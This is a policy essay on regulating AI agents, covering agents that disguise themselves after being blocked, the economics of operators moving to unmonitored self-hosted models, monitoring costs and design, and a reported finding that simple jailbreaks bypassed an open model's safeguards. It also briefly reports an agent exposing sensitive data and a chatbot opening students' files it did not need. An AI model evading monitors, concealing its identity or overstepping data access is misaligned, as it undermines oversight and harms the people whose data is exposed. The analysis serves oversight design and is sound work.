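The clearest case of a company hiding its agents' identity after a restriction also involves Perplexity. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, documented Perplexity using undeclared agents to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. TollBit had recorded a 19% fall in visits from Perplexity's declared agents that spring, and suggested disguised agents or outside scraping services as possible reasons. Amazon's case is similar because Perplexity knew that a declared shopping agent would be unwelcome.

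Other evidence suggests that blocking crawlers doesn't usually lead them to stop identifying themselves, at least not quickly. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, describes a media company that began slowing down AI training crawlers in July 2025. The crawlers' traffic dropped sharply and faded away, though ByteDance's and Meta's crawlers took longer to leave, and Emmons saw no switch to more evasive methods.

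Yet Emmons, whose employer Akamai sells defences against scrapers, also argues that demand shifts to evasive scrapers when companies block AI bots. Emmons's evidence is that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots across Akamai's network. This figure doesn't show whether evasive traffic rose after a block, and Emmons notes that such scrapers have existed for years. The media company's experience is better evidence, although a crawler that successfully disguised itself would also have seemed to fade away.

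The Duke experiment is another small test. If disallowing declared bots had pushed their operators towards headless browsers, requests from those browsers should have risen under the full ban. Kim and colleagues recorded 2,777 such requests when the file only set a crawl delay, 4,207 when it disallowed all but one section, and 1,282 when it disallowed everything. These counts show no sign of displacement, but they cover one site for a few weeks and leave out agents that passed for ordinary browsers.

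The six chatbots that Seiden and colleagues found using ordinary browser names also did so when the test sites had no robots.txt file, so restrictions on those sites can't have been the reason. But a company that expects some sites to block its chatbot may well have it use a browser name on every site.

Meanwhile, agent traffic was growing fast for reasons unrelated to oversight. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites the security firm HUMAN's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851%, or almost eightyfold, in a year. It remained a tiny share of total traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). An agent needs a full browser for many of these tasks, so it may resemble a person even if its developer never meant to disguise it.

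Blocking probably caused some of the concealment, since Perplexity's behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. Much of the rest would likely have happened without blocking, as browser-based agents became more common. Nobody has counted how many declared visits stopped, how many moved to search engines' indexes and how many continued under another name, so the displacement share can't be calculated.

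### When declaring oneself only leads to being blocked

Suppose the importer's agent is collecting prices from ten shipping sites. Four of them block every agent that declares itself, and each of the ten catches and blocks one in ten undeclared agents. The agent gets six prices if it declares itself and an average of nine if it doesn't. So the importer has a reason to hide the agent even when the importer has nothing else to conceal.

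More generally, let b be the chance that a site blocks a declared agent, d the chance that it catches an undeclared one, v the value of a successful visit, and P any extra penalty for getting caught. Declaring pays if:

b × v < d × (v + P)

If learning a price is worth $5 to the importer, the penalty would have to exceed $15 per detection to make declaring its agent more profitable than leaving it undeclared. With no penalty, declaring is more profitable only if sites block declared agents less often than they catch undeclared ones.

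Better detection would help and may be feasible. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports a test of four statistical models on 600 visits by people, simple bots and AI agents. The models confused some bots with agents but never confused people with either. Only 24 of the visits were human, though, so the true rate at which the models mistake people for machines could be as high as about 12%. A shop would soon switch off a system that turned away 12% of its customers. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7–15% of real traffic.

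Cloudflare has given agents less reason to identify themselves on some sites. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, websites that newly join Cloudflare's network block agents by default on pages with advertisements. Verified bots used to get in by default, but now they can get in only if the site accepts their category. Unverified bots are still blocked by default, so hiding that it is an agent helps an agent only if it can pass for a person.

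### Signatures, payment and separate entrances for agents

By May 2026, some Google agents had begun signing their requests with Web Bot Auth, a protocol Google described as experimental. According to TollBit (2026), Google-Agent has more ways to prove its identity than most AI companies offer.

A signature protects an honest agent from impostors who use its name, but it rewards the agent only if sites admit signed agents more readily than unsigned ones. It also makes the agent easier to block. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare's network, so the company hopes the threat of losing trusted status will keep operators honest. Cloudflare has also proposed a way for outside browsing services to identify the AI company they are working for.

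Payment could give site owners a reason to let agents in. TollBit redirects unwelcome bots to a page where they can buy access at a price the publisher sets. Visits to these pages grew by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but that figure counts every bot sent to the page, whether or not it paid. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that payments and liability for agents remain unsolved. PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them.

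Other companies, including Visa, DoorDash and the payments company Stripe, now offer text-based interfaces designed for agents, so agents that use them don't need to imitate a person clicking through a website. Stripe reported that 70% of the commands used to access its data this way come from agents. Developers seem willing to use an interface meant for agents when it works better than the human one, though Stripe's customers probably had little reason to hide their agents in the first place.

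## Estimating displacement from a proposed rule for agents

Nobody has yet measured how many agents a logging rule drives out of sight, so anyone judging a draft rule has to estimate it. A simple way to start is to ask what an operator, meaning whoever decides where an agent runs, would gain and lose by leaving. The operator leaves the monitored channel when

C + R > Q + S + P

C is the cost of complying, R the value of not being recorded, Q the loss from using a weaker model, S the cost of switching, and P the expected penalty. All five can be measured in dollars a year, with one-off costs spread over the life of the new system.

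Suppose a rule adds $100 a year to the furniture importer's bill, and the managers would pay $2,000 a year to keep their suppliers' prices from a regulator. Rebuilding the freight agent in-house costs $9,000, or $3,000 a year over three years. Because this is more than the other two amounts combined, they would stay even if the open-weight model were just as good and nobody would catch them. If they valued secrecy at $5,000 a year, they would leave unless the loss of quality and the expected penalty together exceeded $2,100 a year.

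C and R should include only what the rule adds. If the AI company already keeps logs for 30 days and the rule requires 30 days, that requirement gives its customers little new reason to move to unmonitored channels. If the rule also lets a regulator read the logs, R is the value of keeping them from the regulator.

### The cost of monitoring

The computing cost depends mainly on how much text the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the tokens a monitoring model reads and writes by their respective prices. If a freight task produces 50 messages of 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens, which costs less than a cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million. A monitor that rereads the whole exchange after every message reads 1,275,000 tokens, which costs $6.38 with GPT-5.5 at $5 per million, before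 any discount for text the model has already read.

Developers have reduced the computation that monitoring needs by running a simple check first. Anthropic's early filters for harmful requests added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a newer version, a simple probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says this version adds about 1%.

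Having a language model judge only some actions also saves time. In tests of *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they happen, having the model judge every action added 2.4 seconds to an average task. Calling it for only 3.1% of actions cut the delay to 0.073 seconds.

A rule that only requires logging needs no classifier, and storing text is cheap. Ten billion tokens, a heavy user's monthly total, come to roughly 40 gigabytes. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, still argue that retaining and processing every step would be impractical for, say, a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. The expensive part is probably the processing, especially the human review. An expert has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. If 1% of 10,000 daily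 tasks raise an alert and each alert takes five minutes to review, the bank needs more than eight hours of review a day.

If providers passed the computing cost on to customers, a 1% price rise would cut use by less than 0.1% on one OpenRouter estimate and by about 1% on the other. A 23.7% rise would cut use by about 1% on the lower estimate and about 20% on the higher one. The higher estimate comes from users switching between hosts of the same model, which wouldn't let them avoid the cost if every host had to comply. The computing cost of efficient monitoring alone would therefore probably drive away few operators.

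### The value of not being recorded

The value customers place on privacy probably matters more than the computing cost, and nobody seems to have estimated it. Microsoft reportedly stopped its employees from using Fable 5 because of a 30-day retention policy, which suggests that some large companies value privacy more than access to a leading model. A regulator could estimate this value roughly from how much extra, if anything, customers pay for a service that keeps no logs.

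Such a figure would describe ordinary trade secrets. It wouldn't show how much a fraudster would pay to avoid a record, and the fraudster's R may matter most.

### The capability gap

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score. The research institute Epoch AI makes similar comparisons and collects them in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

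| Date | What the group compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Raschka) | 93 days |
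| December 2026 | General ability, best US open model (Raschka) | 177 days |

The lag grows over time even if no new models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

How much the lag matters depends on the task. If the freight agent worked well on the best closed model available in September, it would probably work about as well on Kimi K3.1 Pro now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks that take people less than eight hours. Mozilla promotes open AI, but its estimate of the lag, about 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's. Q may be near zero for routine office work, but a company that relies on agents for the longest projects could lose a lot.

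An operator who insists on using a small office machine gives up more capability, because the best open-weight models are too large to run on it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. Renting a larger server avoids most of that loss.

### Switching costs and penalties

The lower price of open-weight models offsets some of the cost of moving. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $15.17 a task with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use developers' advertised prices, so a company running an open-weight model on its own hardware would pay a different amount.

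But operators could already save this money before the rule. The software company whose agents read ten billion tokens a month could save about $48,000 a month by moving from GPT-5.5 to the cheapest open model. If it has considered switching and stayed, it must value the better quality and avoiding the trouble of switching at that much or more. A 1% monitoring charge adds about $500 a month, which would change its decision only if it was already close to leaving. The estimate is less reliable for companies that never considered switching, because a new rule may prompt them to consider it.

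The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine with a one-in-1,000 chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $1,000. No reliable figure exists for the chance of detecting a self-hosted agent. If the rule binds only hosted providers, the expected penalty is zero, because an operator who switches to self-hosting breaks no law.

### Comparing the terms with stock trading

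| Term | Trader | Agent running alone | Agent dealing with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Fees and price limits, known to a fraction of a cent | Logs, screening and review | The same, plus identifying itself |
| Value of not being recorded | Rivals can't see the order, but the regulator gets a record | Possibly no outside record at all | Smaller, because banks and websites keep records |
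| Loss of quality | The order may not find a counterparty | A weaker model | A weaker model, and some refusals |
| Switching cost | Low for a broker with existing connections | Rebuilding the agent | Rebuilding it, and perhaps opening new accounts |
| Expected penalty | Detection is likely because venues report trades | Detection is unlikely | Higher if counterparties check for agents |

The largest difference is in how much moving reduces quality. A trader needs a counterparty, so the value of moving depends on how many others move. An agent that analyses the importer's sales records on a private server works equally well whether or not anyone else has left.

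Traders may all stay until enough of them move together, while operators of stand-alone agents can leave one at a time. If only a few traders leave in the first months, a regulator can't conclude that the rest will stay.

The freight agent is in between, because the bank and the shipping companies can refuse to deal with it. If three of ten shipping companies turned away agents without an identifier from a monitored provider, the importer would lose those three quotes by leaving, which would raise Q. An agent that buys from and sells to other agents is closest to a trader, because those agents must be willing to deal with it outside the monitored channel.

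### Who leaves

How much oversight is lost also depends on who leaves. Zhu's *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (2014) models who leaves when traders choose between an exchange, which always fills an order, and a dark pool, which offers the midpoint price but may leave the order unfilled. Some traders have private information about a share's true value, while the rest trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

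Suppose uninformed investors in a dark pool want to buy 100 shares and sell 100, so they can all trade. Now informed traders learn that the share is underpriced and try to buy another 100 in the pool. Buy orders now total 200 shares and sell orders total 100, so a buyer has a 50% chance of trading, while a seller is certain to trade. Uninformed investors are equally likely to be buying or selling, so their average chance is 75%. The informed traders are all buying, so their chance is 50%, and if they can't trade in the pool, they may face a worse price on the exchange.

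This risk pushes informed traders towards the exchange and uninformed ones towards the pool. Under certain conditions, prices on the exchange then become more informative, though trading there also becomes more expensive. Some informed traders still use the pool, and more of them do when prices are volatile. Zhu leaves out practices such as pinging and automatic routing between venues.

Not all the research agrees. In *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, Ye and Zhu (2018; a different Zhu) model a single large informed trader. The dark pool's market share in their model rises when this trader is active, and rises more when the information is worth more. They report supporting evidence from trades by activist investors. An activist with valuable information may care more about hiding a large purchase than about the risk of a delay.

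The case for expecting the most secretive to leave is stronger for agents than for traders. Fraudsters who run their own agents don't compete for a limited supply of sellers, so one fraudster's move doesn't make moving less rewarding for the next. Their R is high, and many won't be deterred by a fine for failing to keep logs because they already risk prison.

Some of the riskiest operators may stay in monitored channels. A criminal attempting a difficult attack may need the best model available. And many dangerous deployments belong to people who don't realize the danger, such as a clinic that has given a badly configured agent access to patient records. The clinic has no more reason to leave monitored channels than the importer does.

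### An example with 1,000 deployments

Suppose operators run 1,000 agents on monitored services. In any unit of expected harm, 980 of them carry a risk of 1 each and 20 carry a risk of 50 each. The total risk is (980 × 1) + (20 × 50) = 1,980.

A rule then leads 80 of the low-risk deployments and all 20 of the high-risk ones to leave. These 100 are 10% of all deployments, but they carry 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 units of risk, about 55% of the total. If the leavers had been a random sample, the regulator would have lost sight of about 10% of the risk. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that all 20 leave is pessimistic, but a regulator that only counted departures could not tell these two cases apart.

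The result changes if the leavers can do less harm with a weaker model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the two government institutes, gives some idea of how much less. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, or about 60% as far. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models, so its success rate was about 15% of theirs. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

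The table applies these ratios only to the 20 high-risk leavers, because the main danger from the 80 low-risk leavers is probably accidents, which a weaker model could make more likely.

| Harm a high-risk leaver can still do | Unseen risk | Total risk | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,080 | 1,980 | 55% |
| 60% (steps reached) | 680 | 1,580 | 43% |
| 15% (attacks completed) | 230 | 1,130 | 20% |
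| 0% (most severe outcome) | 80 | 980 | 8% |

The same test results support estimates from 8% to 43%, depending on which result best represents real harm. They also overstate what an attacker loses by leaving the closed models, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A customer of the public versions would face refusals, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

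The capability gap between open-weight and restricted models had also narrowed within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this newer open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits by itself, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI also found the model highly capable. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

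A particular dangerous ability seems to reach open-weight models in well under a year, but a rule lasts for years, so estimates of its effect should use the 100% row as well as the more optimistic ones.

### When a rule is worth having despite displacement

If nobody was monitoring the 20 high-risk agents before the rule, the regulator loses no oversight when they leave. They did 1,000 units of harm on the provider's service and will do at most 1,000 elsewhere, assuming the substitute is no better. Any harm the rule prevents among the 900 operators who stay is a gain to weigh against the cost of compliance.

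That gain could be large, because operators with nothing to hide also have accidents. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Monitoring might have shortened the exposure, and an ordinary company has little reason to avoid a rule that helps it find its own mistakes.

As with the 100 would-be abusers discussed earlier, the danger is that the rule drives away people whom the provider was already stopping. Let m be the fraction by which the rule cuts harm among those who stay, and k the harm a high-risk operator does after leaving, as a multiple of the harm before. Total harm falls if:

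m × (risk that stays) > (k − 1) × (high-risk total that leaves)

Suppose the provider had been stopping half of the high-risk operators' attempts. Leaving doubles what they can do, but using a weaker model reduces that to 60% of the doubled amount, so k is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The rule then has to prevent more than 200 of the 900 units that stay, or 22%. If the open model is as good as the closed one, k is 2 and the rule would have to prevent more than 1,000 units, which is impossible because only 900 stay.

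The estimate is very sensitive to how many high-risk operators leave. If only ten of the 20 leave and k is 1.2, the rule has to prevent 100 of the remaining 1,400 units, or 7%. Before refining the other terms, a regulator would do well to find out what providers currently catch and whether the people they catch would stay.

The value of m is also uncertain. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If he is right about a particular kind of agent, even complete logs might prevent little harm. A rule that also drove away people the provider had been stopping would then be hard to justify.

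### Rules that bind only some developers

The estimate so far treats the AI company's own behaviour as fixed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows why it might change. In the paper's model, a general developer builds an AI system with safety level x, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and raises the level to y. The two companies share revenue, which grows with y. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

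Suppose the developer and the specialist split revenue evenly. With simple illustrative numbers, the developer's profit is 2y − x² and the specialist's is 2y − (y − x)². Without a rule, the developer chooses x = 1, the specialist raises it to y = 2, and each earns 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.9. The developer can spend nothing on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 3.8, while the specialist still earns 0.19 and so stays in business. The rule lowers final safety from 2 to 1.9.

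Setting standards for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 1.2 and the specialist 2.3, final safety is 2.3 and they earn 3.16 and 3.39 respectively, each more than it earned without a rule. Each gains because the other can't cut back. These figures are for a fixed revenue split, but Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split and still find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings.

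A rule that required only the importer to monitor its hiring agent could similarly lead the AI company to reduce its own monitoring. But the model doesn't predict displacement, because its companies can only comply or drop out, with no option equivalent to the server in the importer's office.

Rules can also leave out open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework therefore treats closed models differently from the open ones that operators are most likely to move to.

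Such a difference may also affect which models developers release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how open a developer chooses to make a model when regulation sets a threshold for counting as open source. When the model's initial performance is low, some thresholds lead the developer to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed. An exemption for open-weight models could have a similar effect. Operators would then have better open-weight models to switch to, which would lower Q after the regulator has made its estimate.

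## Choosing a design that limits displacement, and testing it

An operator leaves a monitored channel when the compliance cost (C) plus the value of not being recorded (R) exceeds the sum of the loss of quality (Q), the switching cost (S) and the expected penalty (P), or C + R > Q + S + P. A regulator can discourage this by making the monitored channel cheaper and less revealing to use, or by making the alternatives riskier and less useful. Nobody has measured how well the designs below work on agents, so the best evidence for them comes from share trading.

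| Design | Term it changes | Market evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define scope by what the agent does | P: self-hosting is no longer a legal way out | US disclosure rules cover dark pools but generally not single-dealer platforms, which have grown |
| Put equal duties on close substitutes | C and R: moving saves nothing | About 70% displacement under Europe's cap, which left substitutes open; about 3% for Canadian retail orders, where every domestic venue had the same minimum |
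| Keep exemptions narrow and count their use | Q and S: exempt users don't have to change anything | Australian brokers reported exempt blocks, so ASIC could see them shrinking |
| Let only regulators read the records | R | Dark-pool users accept a regulator's record that rivals can't see |
| Use a common log format | C | US firms send linked order records to one audit trail |
| Reward identification | Q: leavers lose the reward | Rule 611 protected displayed prices, but hidden trading still grew |
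| Put duties on firms that agents need | P and Q | Investors normally need a broker, and brokers must report |

### Scope, substitutes and exemptions

A rule for purchasing agents could cover any software that commits money without a person approving the purchase, whoever runs it. Matias and Zhang object to basing a rule's scope on computing power. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) share that objection in *Regulating AI Agents*, and they also object to basing scope on a system's intended use or the size of its developer.

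In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill against bots that read news sites without identifying themselves, and it defined those bots by their behaviour. The bill still needed the governor's signature when Digital Watch's *New York moves to curb undisclosed news scraping by AI bots* covered it. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*, the bill applies to any software that retrieves, scrapes or otherwise accesses a website, including AI agents, and sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Taken alone, that definition would also cover an ordinary web browser.

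A narrower definition is easier to avoid. The furniture importer could escape the purchasing rule above by having a clerk approve every payment. A clerk who approves 200 payments in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, so the agent is still making the decisions. The rule would need a definition of what counts as approval.

Another option is to define scope by where an agent operates. Two members of the US Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). That scope could include the server in the importer's office, though somebody would still have to find the agent there.

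To find the close substitutes, a regulator can ask what the importer would do once the rule took effect. The importer might switch to a smaller provider, rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, run one itself or use a browser assistant that shops through a clerk's account. The June draft of a US Senate bill, Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers some of these options. It counts a user who runs an agent privately as a provider, with the same duties as a company that offers agents to others.

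However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act on a platform as the user. Perplexity's shopping assistant works this way, so one close substitute already exists. Equal duties can also be enforced unequally, because a large provider that fails to keep logs is likely to get caught, while a company that fails to log its own agent may not be.

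Exemptions need similar care because an operator can use one without changing models or providers. If small payments are exempt, the rule can apply to an operator's total payments to the same seller over 30 days, so that five payments of $1,000 count as one of $5,000. American derivatives regulation offers a precedent. Chan and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects the identities of large traders so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers.

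This fails if the operator can appear under several names, so even exempt purchases need a stable identifier for the operator, though not a full log. Providers could report only the number and total value of exempt purchases in a few size bands, which would be enough to show a suspicious cluster just below the limit.

### Who can read the records

Many operators mainly want to hide their suppliers and prices from competitors. R falls for them if only a regulator can read the log, and falls further if the regulator needs a specific reason to read it. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that officials can see. Officials might normally see only totals, and get records with names after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent can be linked to a legal person without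 making that person's name public.

Suppose the importer would pay $5,000 a year to keep its log from a regulator who could read it at any time. If officials could open the log only during a fraud investigation, and the managers put the chance of an investigation at one in 50 a year, R might fall to about $100. Rebuilding the agent in-house would still cost $3,000 a year, so the managers would stay with the current agent.

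Access limits do little to keep a fraudster in the monitored channel, because the regulator, from whom the fraudster is hiding, can still read the logs. The limits can also keep people harmed by an agent from seeing the evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) rejects the idea that more logging is always better and proposes limiting what each record can be used for and how long it is kept, but it also argues that people who need to question an action should have access to the evidence. For example, a supplier whose order an agent wrongly cancelled could ask the regulator to check the log and release only the entry for that order.

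Under the draft AI AGENT Act, agents would instead keep real-time records for their users, who could see them on request and have them deleted. This makes sense in a consumer law, where the main worry is that the agent will act against the user's interests. But the records would be a poor basis for investigating users, since a dishonest user could have the evidence deleted.

### A log format that investigators can use

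A common format lowers C because a provider can build its logging system once instead of adapting it for each customer and regulator. No such format is in general use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that the software used to build agents produces inconsistent logs not designed for audits, and sketches a minimal alternative. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a protocol for logging an agent's session, which the AI Act leaves undefined. It also cites a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which logs of critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's details and its outcome.

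*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet a legal duty and still be of little use. If the importer's log shows that the agent paid a shipping company $5,000 at 10:42 but not what the importer instructed, an investigator can't tell whether the agent had permission to spend more than $3,000. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that banks may have the same problem, because they may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The format should therefore record the user's spending limit alongside each payment.

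The design also needs an identifier that passes from one agent to the next. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes systems in which one agent fetches documents, another draws conclusions from them and a third assembles the outcome, so each agent's log shows only part of the decision.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) warns that developers can't yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted. A logging rule can still require a record of actions and permissions, which is enough to show that an agent overspent even if its reasons stay unclear.

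### Rewards for identified agents

The AI AGENT Act would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to admit registered agents on fair terms, but would let them refuse unregistered ones. An independent body could certify a provider, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would presume that a certified provider was meeting its duties unless someone showed otherwise. An operator who left the registered channel would lose both the guaranteed access and the presumption of compliance.

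Chan and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators could take good monitoring into account when deciding whether a user is liable for harm. This incentive could also reach users of self-hosted agents. It would appeal to a company that fears lawsuits but would have little effect on a criminal.

Other bills rely on bans, such as the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. It would require crawlers to identify themselves accurately and state their purpose, according to Rep. Laurel Lee's office, and ban bots that pose as people in connection with generative AI services. A ban deters only operators who expect to get caught, but guaranteed access can work even when sites catch few undeclared agents.

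The reward has to be worth having, though. Rule 611's reward for displaying orders was weak. The AI AGENT Act lets platforms charge reasonable fees for heavy use, and high fees could weaken this reward too.

The bill would also do little for the importer, because few shipping companies have 50 million American customers. The draft lets the FTC accept registrations on the provider's word and allows 180 days to evaluate them, so a dishonest provider might have months of access before the evaluation is finished. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority.

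Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes a version that keeps the FTC registry and the plan for technical standards. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Duties on payment firms, cloud hosts and websites

A self-hosted purchasing agent still has to pay for what it buys. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could restrict agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. This restriction raises Q because the agent loses a service it needs. It also raises P because the bank's records make an unlogged agent easier to find.

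Payment companies have their own reasons to identify agents. The president of Ant Digital Technologies, a Chinese financial technology company, has warned that firms used to "know your customer" rules will next have to know the customer's agent (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). Visa and Mastercard have released tools for managing the risk from agents and are working with Ant International on a shared protocol (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Visa and Mastercard also belong to a group of about two dozen firms that plans to standardise how customers authorise agents' payments (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

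Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A regulator could build on this framework by requiring payment firms to store an agent's identifier and spending limit with each payment. This requirement would fail if an agent typed a person's card number into an ordinary web page.

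Cloud hosts can notice unusually large deployments from the computing power they use. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts could then ask the customer for proof of monitoring. This might catch a company running thousands of agents, but a single agent that makes 20 purchases a day would use too little computing power to be noticed, and an agent on an office server doesn't use a cloud host.

Websites deal with agents directly, but many would rather block them than keep records about them. If a law made a shop liable for every unidentified agent, the shop might turn away all agents, which would encourage operators to disguise them. Any law that places duties on websites should therefore also require them to admit properly identified agents to whatever an ordinary customer can use.

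For purchasing agents, payment firms are the best place to start. Regulators already supervise them, and they already keep a record of each transaction.

### Objections to monitoring agents

Even a short log can be intrusive, since a list of the shops where someone's agent spent money may reveal an illness or a religion. The best way to limit this is to record less and exempt personal purchases. Chan and colleagues think that visibility into business use may matter more than into personal use. A business purchasing log could record only the seller, amount, time, spending limit and approver, leaving out conversations and the items bought. It would still contain some sensitive information, such as a company's payments to a bankruptcy lawyer, which is a reason to keep it only briefly.

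Privacy law may discourage companies from logging their agents. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls this the "Telemetry Paradox" in comments to the US standards agency NIST. A hospital that uses an agent to process insurance claims needs detailed records to detect attacks and billing errors, but the records may contain protected health information. European data protection law requires the hospital to keep data secure and to collect no more than necessary. The AI Act's six-month retention duty is subject to that law.

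American companies face a similar dilemma. The FTC has penalised the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and has ordered Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, to delete data it no longer needs. ICLE argues that companies unsure what is allowed log less than they should, especially small ones that can't afford much legal advice.

If ICLE is right, a logging duty could be less burdensome for some companies than it looks, because it would clarify which records they may lawfully keep. ICLE proposes that NIST define the records that security requires, so that other agencies can protect companies that keep only those records.

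But its evidence comes mostly from research on investment in other fields, and legal doubt is not the only cause of poor records. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university whose chatbot had opened students' personal files without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record, because no rule required one and nobody was responsible for keeping one.

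Government surveillance is a more serious worry than an individual leak. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A regulator can reduce the danger by leaving records with the firms that made them, requesting them case by case and publishing how many requests it makes. This would slow investigators and make patterns across several providers harder to see. These limits also depend on the agency following its own rules. Goodman notes that the US president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners, which makes the agency less independent.

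Small firms would pay more per customer for logging. If a logging system costs $50,000 to build, it adds $50 per customer for a provider with 1,000 customers and five cents for one with a million. ICLE cites a study that found Europe's data protection law caused about a third of the apps on Google Play to leave the market. Exempting small providers would protect them, but operators who dislike logs could then switch to those providers. Free logging software in a common format is better because it lowers the cost without exempting anyone.

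Large providers could also gain if banks and websites accepted agents only from a few certified companies. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for certifying identifiers. A similar service would let the importer certify its own agent. The certificate would prove who controls the agent but not that it behaves well, so high-risk uses would need further checks.

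Researchers who work with open-weight models would have good reason to object to a rule that covered anyone running an agent, because they need to modify models freely, often without a company's support. The best way to meet this objection is to impose duties only when an agent's actions affect others, such as when it spends money or contacts outside systems. For example, a student testing a purchasing agent in a simulated shop would not have to report anything.

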